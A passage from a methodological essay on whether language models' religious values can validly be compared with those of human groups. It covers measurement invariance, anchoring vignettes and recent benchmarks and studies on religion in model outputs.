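However, the studies may overstate the effect of nationality. People in one country usually answer the same translation of a survey, or one of a few, under the same survey procedures. In Turkey, for example, one survey asked women about the Friday prayer instead of mosque attendance. Country-specific differences like this make people of different religions in the same country look more alike, and people of the same religion in different countries look less alike. Without scalar invariance, researchers can't separate this effect from real similarity between people in the same country.

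### One label, many kinds of believer

People with the same religious label also differ in how devout they are. In the four countries that Czymara and Eisentraut studied, Muslim immigrants rated their own religiosity at 7.5 out of 10 on average, Christian natives at 5.8 and non-religious natives at 2.3. The table shows how much higher Muslims scored on tradition and conformity, before and after the researchers controlled for religiosity.

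| | Compared with Christians, before / after | Compared with the non-religious, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.106 / 0.081 | 0.448 / 0.003 |
| France | 0.079 / 0.109 | 0.318 / 0.052 |
| Germany | 0.326 / 0.116 | 0.520 / −0.058 |
| Sweden | 0.490 / −0.265 | 0.701 / −0.164 |

After the adjustment, the only statistically significant difference is between Muslims and Christians in Sweden, where Christians score higher. An apparently Muslim value may therefore be largely a value of devout people. The researchers urge caution because the adjusted model does not meet the usual standards of fit. The adjustment also relies on self-rated religiosity, an item that has not worked the same way across countries.

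The association of religiosity with tradition and conformity also varied by group and country. In Sweden, it was much stronger among Muslims (a standardised effect of 0.46) than among Christians (0.16), while in France it was somewhat weaker among Muslims (0.20) than among Christians (0.28). A model that matches the average Muslim in one country could therefore be far from both the most and the least devout Muslims there.

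Denominations within a world religion also differ, and White and colleagues found that the distances between them followed their shared historical descent. In the European comparison, Protestants matched the models better than Catholics or Orthodox Christians did, a difference that a single Christian category would have hidden.

### How often models mention religion

Two studies from May 2026 examine what models write instead of using attitude scales. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models mention religion when a user asks about everyday ethical matters such as grief, forgiveness, marriage or lying to friends. The questions do not mention religion. The researchers took 205 from real conversations with ChatGPT and 138 from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources.

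The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans, each of whom rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was around 3 ("maybe"). The researchers then gave 27 models the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people and models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 27, checked all the answers and gave full credit for any religious reference. The average score was 0.084, meaning about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

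It seems clear that models seldom mention religion in such answers. How far they fall short of people's expectations is much less clear:

- The researchers chose the 150 questions because the mismatch was large, so part of the gap comes from the selection.
- An earlier filter had kept only those ChatGPT questions for which religion would likely belong in a strong answer, in the judgement of a language model.
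- The raters were asked to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and they may expect something else from a chatbot.

Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the human and model scales are not directly comparable, since the human scale measures expectations and the model scale measures behaviour. The correlation between them across all 343 questions does not depend on the scales having the same zero or unit. It was only 0.257, so models did not reliably mention religion where people most expected it. But when most answers contain no religious reference, model scores vary little, which can lower the correlation.

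The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to the abstract, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and meaning than on practical ones about grief or marriage, but the benchmark results show higher scores for grief than for worldview and ethics. Perhaps the abstract describes the full set of questions, and selecting the questions with the largest mismatches removed the existential ones on which models did mention religion.

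### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, asked 20 models to respond to a user who has belonged to one religion all their life and now feels drawn to another. Fourteen groups, including atheists and agnostics, give 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, and so 3,640 responses. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each religion, the researchers calculated

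directional preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

All 20 models favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and leaving Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. The odds that a model encouraged the user were 67% lower for joining the Witnesses than for joining Catholicism, and 58% higher for leaving. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism, but for nine of the fourteen groups they disagreed too much to support a general claim. Grok 4.20 treated joining and leaving most unequally. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage it. In a test with three models and four of the groups, rewording the user's message did not change the overall pattern.

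These preferences are relative to the fourteen groups in the study. Every rating counts once toward joining one religion and once toward leaving another, so the fourteen preferences must add up to zero. Suppose a model gives a neutral rating of 4 to every change except joining the Witnesses, which it rates 2. The Witnesses' preference is then −2, and each of the other thirteen gets about +0.15, although the model has encouraged nobody to join them. Some of the apparent preference for other religions may therefore come from warnings about the Witnesses. These warnings can't fully explain the preference for Catholicism, because they would raise the other religions' scores equally.

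Israelsen and colleagues do not treat every asymmetry as bias, since religions differ in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept converts. In one response, GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant that Jehovah's Witnesses may shun people who leave. A current member might call this warning prejudiced even if a former member considers it fair advice. Jewish tradition is cautious about accepting converts, so a rabbi might approve of a reply that GPT-5.4 rates as discouraging.

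### Do raters of different faiths mean the same thing?

Neither study infers a trait from questionnaire answers, so neither needs invariance in the usual sense. But both rely on ratings, which must meet a similar requirement. Raters of different faiths should rate the same answer equally for religious relevance or fairness, unless they really differ in what they want from a model.

Wingate and colleagues found that people who were more religious expected more references to religion. This could be a real difference in expectations, or religious and secular people could have different ideas of what counts as religious. Each question received only about 33 ratings, which is too few to tell. Catholics were 21.9% of the sample, so they gave about seven of those ratings. Muslims are only about 1% of American adults, so most questions probably had no Muslim rater.

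Whether an answer counts as religious can depend heavily on how religion is defined. When asked what to do about past mistakes, GPT-5.4 advised the user to name what they had done, apologise without excuses and perhaps talk to a "spiritual advisor". The answer was scored as containing no religion, but a Jewish or Catholic reader might see something close to repentance in it, and a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader.

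In the study of conversions, six people from the research group rated 28 responses and agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) and with GPT-5.4 (0.90). This does not show that a Hindu, a Jehovah's Witness and an atheist would agree on the ratings. The six people and GPT-5.4 also differed over replies that presented two faiths as compatible, such as one that described moving from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as a natural development. The people rated these replies as encouraging because the user would gain new beliefs, while GPT-5.4 tended to rate them as discouraging because the user would keep the old ones. Members of faiths that require exclusive commitment might well agree with GPT-5.4.

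Such disagreements matter in practice because companies are seeking religious guidance for their models. According to *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, Anthropic has met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Such an average makes sense only if different groups' views can be measured on the same scale.

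The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a rule book from which companies can extract moral principles. He argues that this view suits scriptural religions, in practice mostly the Abrahamic ones, and may distort faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. The same objection applies to the ratings, because Wingate and colleagues told their raters to look for things such as God, commandments, repentance, holy texts, pastors, bishops and imams. That list covers little of a religion that consists mainly of offerings at a household shrine.

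## What a valid comparison needs

The evidence a comparison needs depends on what researchers conclude from it. They need little more than the exact prompt, the model's version and a record of its answers to report that a model answered 4 to the God question. But to conclude that the model's religiosity is closer to Christians' than to Muslims', they have to show that a 4 stands for the same amount of religiosity in Christians, Muslims and the model.

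### Evidence for five kinds of claim

In this table, balanced keying includes showing the answer options in both orders.

| Claim | Reliability | Balanced keying | Invariance among people | Invariance between people and model | Refusals | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This model gave this answer" | how often repeated runs give it | no | no | no | how often the model declines | no |
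| "Model A scores higher than model B" | a gap larger than the spread across runs and prompts | yes | no | no | both models scored on the same items | no |
| "The ranking of models holds in two languages" | rankings that repeat within each language | yes, in both languages | no | no | the same items in both languages | no |
| "The model is closer to group X than to group Y" | a gap larger than the errors in all three scores | yes | scalar | scalar | the same items for the model and both groups | scores that predict similar behaviour in people and the model |
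| "Simulated groups differ as the real ones do" | a gap that reappears with new personas and prompts | yes | scalar | metric, plus equal intercepts in the simulated groups | the rate in each simulated group | simulated answers that predict what real members do |

Claims about groups are about latent traits, not just answers and scores. Papers often report that "model A scores higher on secular values" and then conclude that "model A is more secular", which is a claim about a trait. That conclusion requires the items to have the same loadings and intercepts in both models, and the scores to predict other behavior of the models.

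Simulated groups need equal intercepts with each other to be compared. Their intercepts don't need to equal those of people, because an error shared by all the simulated groups cancels out when one group's mean is subtracted from another's.

A simulation should also do better than a simple guess. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had models estimate how demographic subgroups would answer survey questions. The better of two methods, used with Claude Haiku 4.5, had an error of 6.08 on a scale from 0 to 100. Assuming that every subgroup answers like the whole nation gave an error of 4.85. Correcting the model's estimates with one subgroup's real answers lowered the error to 5.62, but the corrected estimates beat the national figures in only 15% of random draws.

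Differences within a country seem especially hard to simulate. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which used the European Social Survey, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals within a country was at most 0.028, whatever the model and prompt. In the human data, five demographic characteristics reached a correlation of 0.210. For one model, about 95% of the variation within countries was random variation between runs. A simulation that gets the gap between two countries right can therefore still be of little use for comparing Muslims and Christians within one of them.

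### The order of work

1. Choose items that earlier tests found invariant in the groups of interest.
2. Keep the survey's wording and answer labels.
3. Balance the keying, and show the options in both orders.
4. Fix the prompts, the scoring and the treatment of refusals in advance.
5. Test invariance between the human groups.
6. Question the model, and report the spread of its answers and its refusals.
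7. Test invariance between people and a sample of models or simulated respondents.
8. Check the scores against behaviour.

A valid comparison first needs human groups that can be compared with each other. Otherwise, the model's answers can't show which group it is closer to.

Keeping a survey's wording can conflict with balancing its keying. Many value surveys have few reverse-keyed items, and if researchers write new ones, they have no human answers to compare with. They then have to survey people again or choose a different questionnaire. Leaving the keying unbalanced is risky. Meyer and colleagues found that a preference for high or low numbers explained most of the variation between models on personality items.

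Small details of wording also matter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put World Values Survey questions to models in 6 to 20 paraphrases each, and the models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalized. In pilot tests, the models also could not reliably spread probabilities over ten-point scales. A shorter scale may give steadier answers from models, but people answered the God question on ten points, so researchers would have to decide how the points on the two scales correspond.

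Answer labels help models use a scale in the right direction. *Silicon sampling* compared prompts that gave only a range of numbers with prompts that also described the two endpoints in words. Adding the descriptions raised the median correlation with real individuals on the same 22 items from 0.010 to 0.079. On reverse-coded items, it also turned a negative effect of the country label into a positive one, as we would expect if the models had been reading those scales backwards.

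Researchers who fix their plan in advance can't choose the prompt that gives the most striking result. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose their measures, comparisons and statistical corrections before questioning any model. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) also set a rule for missing answers. They tested 35 open-weight model set-ups on four collections of scenarios, and reported a claim as supported only if at least 80% of the answers in every collection were usable. They treated unusable answers as missing rather than neutral.

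When the budget is limited, varying the prompt is usually more useful than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The spread across prompts also shows whether a difference between models is larger than the noise, which Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio is designed to test.

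### A claim that fails

The numbers in this example are invented. Many Muslims and many Christians in one country answered the same survey in the same language. A researcher wants to claim that a model's religiosity is closer to that of the Christians than to that of the Muslims. The survey has five statements suitable for measuring religiosity, each rated from 1 to 10. One is "A religious person should pray every day". Of the other four, two are forward-keyed and two are reverse-keyed. The researcher recodes the reverse-keyed ratings so that a higher number always means more religious.

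| | Muslims | Christians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily prayer | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the other four | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Average of all five | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

On all five statements, the model is 0.7 points from the Muslims and 0.2 from the Christians. The human averages are accurate to about 0.03 points. The model's average comes from thirty prompts, half with the options reversed, and is accurate to about 0.05. An error in the model's score counts twice in the difference between the two distances, because it moves the model closer to one group and farther from the other. But that difference is 0.5 points, much larger than the likely error. The model also never refused, so the claim looks sound.

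Full invariance already fails between the human groups. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowers CFI by 0.004, which is acceptable, but constraining the intercepts as well lowers it by another 0.021, which is too much. The cause is the prayer statement, which Muslims rate 1.5 points higher than equally religious Christians do, perhaps because Islam prescribes daily prayer. When the researcher lets that statement's intercept differ between the groups, constraining the other intercepts lowers CFI by only 0.005. The groups can then be compared, and the Muslims are more religious by about 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

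The researcher can't correct the model's score in the same way, because nobody knows whether the Muslim intercept, the Christian one or neither applies to its answer about prayer. The obvious solution is to leave that statement out. On the other four statements, the model is 0.1 points from the Muslims and 0.5 from the Christians, which is the opposite of the original claim.

Suppose a researcher gives four statements about religion to forty models. Among people, agreement with the forward-keyed statements correlates at −0.7 with agreement with the reverse-keyed ones. Across the models the correlation is +0.4, so models that accept "Religion guides my decisions" also tend to accept "I rarely think about religion". Even configural invariance fails, because the statements don't reflect one trait in models as they do in people.

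The researcher has no reason to go on to examine behaviour, but can still report that the model's average answer to four named statements was closer to the Muslims' and its answer about daily prayer was closer to the Christians'.

### What can be done when invariance fails

Reporting answers item by item, as in this example, does not require the items to measure the same trait. But errors on single items no longer cancel out, and at the 5% level about two in forty items will show a significant difference by chance. Researchers should therefore name the items that matter before they see the answers.

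Partial invariance with anchor items can be enough to compare human groups. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale (CES-D)* compared elderly Chinese and Dutch respondents. Constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered CFI by 0.014, but only by 0.007 after the researchers freed two items, "failure" and "good". They chose these items by repeatedly searching for the worst fit, so they might have freed different items in a new sample. The safest way to score a language model is to use only the items that were not freed.

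Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in how people use an answer scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked respondents to rate themselves and then several imaginary people on the same scale. Every respondent rates the same imaginary people, so differences in those ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

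King and colleagues' best-known example concerns how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Respondents in China rated their own say higher than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted a ruling party out of office. One of the five vignettes described a man without clean drinking water who cannot vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the answers were corrected using the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

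The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from 1 (below the lowest) to 7 (above the highest). In this invented example, Lena never thinks about God, Daniel prays when someone is ill, and Amina prays before every important decision.

| Importance of God | Lena | Daniel | Amina | Self | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
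| Respondent 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5, between Daniel and Amina |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6, level with Amina |
| Model | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4, level with Daniel |

Respondent 2 gives a lower self-rating than Respondent 1 but comes out as more religious. The method could be useful for models because one that leans toward high numbers should also give them to Lena and Daniel, which would cancel the lean. If a model gives everyone the same number, its position could be anything from 2 to 6, so its answers contain no information. People also produce such ties, and sometimes put the vignettes in the wrong order, as *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes.

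The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. A model that avoids claiming beliefs could rate itself 1 but rate the people in the vignettes normally, and the method would treat this reticence as a lack of religion. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of the trait in a given vignette, apart from random error. A vignette about someone who prays five times a day might suggest ordinary observance to a Muslim and exceptional devotion to a Protestant.

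Both assumptions often fail among people. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested them on older adults in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition, and found that both failed in comparisons between countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that the two also conflict, because a detailed description helps respondents understand a vignette in the same way but makes it harder for them to identify with the person in it. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) note that vignettes make surveys longer and more tiring, and they tried pictures instead. The extra length is not a problem for a model, but the people it is compared with would have to rate the same vignettes.

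King and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure, including theirs, can produce comparable measures if the trait has no common meaning across groups. Researchers can instead write separate items for each tradition, such as items about fasting and charity for Muslims and about offerings at a household altar for Taiwanese who honour their ancestors. They could then report how closely a model's answers match those of practising members of each group. But a better match on one set would not show that the model is closer to that group, because one set may be easier to agree with.

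### Items chosen by the people who hold a value

Whoever writes items for a tradition may be wrong about what its members think. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses raters' own values to determine what an item measures. It contains 104 queries that people had put to chatbots, internet forums and an advice column, each with five replies written by GPT-4o. About 46 people rated each reply, and a reply counts as an item for a value if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores for that value on the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Song and colleagues later used these queries and replies to test questionnaires.

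Han and colleagues had good reason not to rely on labels. They tested samples from two datasets in which annotators had judged which values a text expresses. Only 5% of the texts in one sample and 10% in the other appealed to people who held the labelled value. When they told GPT-4o to write replies expressing a particular value, only 11.25% of the replies matched it.

Some of the correlations used to select items may be due to chance. With 46 raters, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.3, positive or negative, in about 4% of cases. With 520 replies and ten values, we would expect roughly 220 such correlations even if no reply were related to any value. Han and colleagues found 549, so many are probably real, but a second group of raters should confirm them before anyone relies on a particular item.

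Forty-four models then rated the replies under six prompts, three of which reversed the options. The models generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. But each scale uses only replies that correlate positively with its value, so a shared preference for high numbers could explain part of this consistency. Reversing the options and subtracting a model's average rating reduce that preference's effect on the value scores.

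Han and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's personas with European Social Survey respondents. The male persona scored 0.58 points higher than the female one on tradition, whereas real women scored 0.11 higher than men. The left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 on hedonism, compared with 0.03 among human respondents. They conclude that the model exaggerates group differences. But the human scores come from Schwartz's questionnaire and the model's from ratings of its replies, so a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on both scales. The reversed gender difference on tradition is therefore better evidence that the model misrepresents these groups than the size of the political gap on hedonism.

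All the raters answered in English and had little ethnic diversity, so the benchmark can't yet compare religious groups. If enough Muslims and Hindus rated the replies, researchers could use the same method to compare them, keeping only replies that appeal to people who value tradition in both groups. They would still have to test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across the groups, because similar correlations don't guarantee this.

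### Ranking models without human data

GYROval avoids most of these problems by making a much weaker claim, that the ranking of models stays the same when circumstances change. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. The scenarios combine seven topics, such as family and work, with four roles for the model and eight aspects of values. Half of the scenarios contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedience with emancipation. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

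In September 2026, Didenko and colleagues reported results for twenty models in English, eleven of which also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W. Without ties, the formula is:

W = 12 × S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here n is the number of models and m is the number of rankings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If three models have the same order in two languages, W is 1. If the top two swap places in one language, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, S is 6, and W is 72 / 96 = 0.75. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, so a W from two rankings can't be compared directly with one from seven. The average correlation between pairs of rankings, shown in brackets in the table, is easier to compare.

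| What changed | Rankings | Emancipative values | Secular values | W that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 (0.966) | 0.994 (0.989) | 0.76 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 (0.901) | 0.895 (0.791) | 0.76 |
| Role | 4 | 0.740 (0.653) | 0.510 (0.347) | 0.37 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.651 (0.593) | 0.497 (0.413) | 0.22 |

The claim about languages holds up well. Scores also differed little between English and Russian, by an average of 0.029 for emancipative values and 0.036 for secular values on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study by the same team, which used one-line questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, found that changing the language often moved scores more than changing the model did. Didenko and colleagues credit the improvement to more concrete scenarios, but the values measured and the models also changed between the two studies. Eight of the eleven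 models come from Russian developers, so the result may not extend to a language that most of the models know less well.

Changing the model's role had a much larger effect. The average score was 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. On emancipative values, DeepSeek v3.2's scores varied by only 0.07 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but T-Lite rose from 19th to 4th. The ranking is therefore dependable near the ends but much less so in the middle. Some of this variation is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios. Even if the models were perfectly stable, the average correlation between roles on secular values would be only about 0.56, compared with the observed 0.35.

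Didenko and colleagues reject measurement invariance across these conditions because the scores shift even where the ranking stays the same. They also found that two of the twenty models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical results in English, so there were effectively nineteen models.

Models can still be ranked without human answers, but the scales may not measure what their names suggest. Nobody knows whether religious people would choose the "sacred" options more often than secular people would, or whether a score of 0.6 is high or low by human standards. Giving the scenarios to a few hundred people who had also answered a religiosity questionnaire would help answer both questions.

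The fixed order of the options is a more serious problem. The answer that counts is usually second, so a tendency to choose the second option could produce the stability that the benchmark reports. The second options were also slightly longer on average and contained nearly twice as many hedging phrases, so a tendency to choose longer or more cautious answers could have the same effect.

When Chetvergov and colleagues presented the options in both orders, their models chose the first one between 39% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. This 27-point range is nearly as wide as the 29-point range of overall scores in GYROval (0.55 to 0.84). Most position effects were smaller than these extremes, and the commercial models in GYROval may be less affected than open-weight ones, but position could still account for a good part of the ranking.

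Didenko and colleagues asked each model every question 30 or 50 times at temperature zero, and the median model gave nearly the same answer each time (about 99.5% agreement). They could have reversed the order of the answer options in half of those runs without adding any more. They plan to repeat the test with both orders on some of the models.

### What would be left of current comparisons

Few published comparisons between models and human groups would meet these demands. Most instruments for models lack reliability statistics, the human scales often fail tests of scalar invariance, and researchers seldom have enough models for a factor analysis. *Position* argues that researchers cannot treat a model's test scores as equivalent to human traits without testing for invariance. One could object that even surveys of people rarely meet this standard, and that applying it would leave the public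 with no information about whose values models resemble.

Data that do not meet the standard for one claim can still support a narrower one. Chetvergov and colleagues built *STONIC* around this principle. They had models rate replies one at a time, choose between pairs, and write their own answers. Of the 17 set-ups with usable data, 10 passed every check for the claim that a model's ratings predict its choices. The median model chose the reply it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counting as half.

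The estimates suggested that a model's ratings and its own writing express the same values in all 18 set-ups where estimates could be calculated. The researchers did not make this broader claim because too many texts lacked a usable value score. GLM-4.7 shows why this caution is sensible. It gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice, preferred a different reply in every pairwise choice, and then wrote an answer about legal options and safety, so an average of the three would not accurately describe any of them.

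Many well-known findings can be narrowed in the same way. GPT-3.5-turbo's resemblance to Swedes and the gap Wightman and colleagues found between Protestants and Muslims both hold for answers to particular questions, and anyone who quotes these findings should say so.

The narrower claims are less interesting to someone who wants to know whether a model shares their faith's outlook, but for many practical purposes they are enough, or a more direct test is available. For example, a company that wants to know how its model treats Muslim users can give the model the same problem from a Muslim and from a Christian user, compare the advice, and have people of both faiths judge it, without placing the model on a scale of religiosity.
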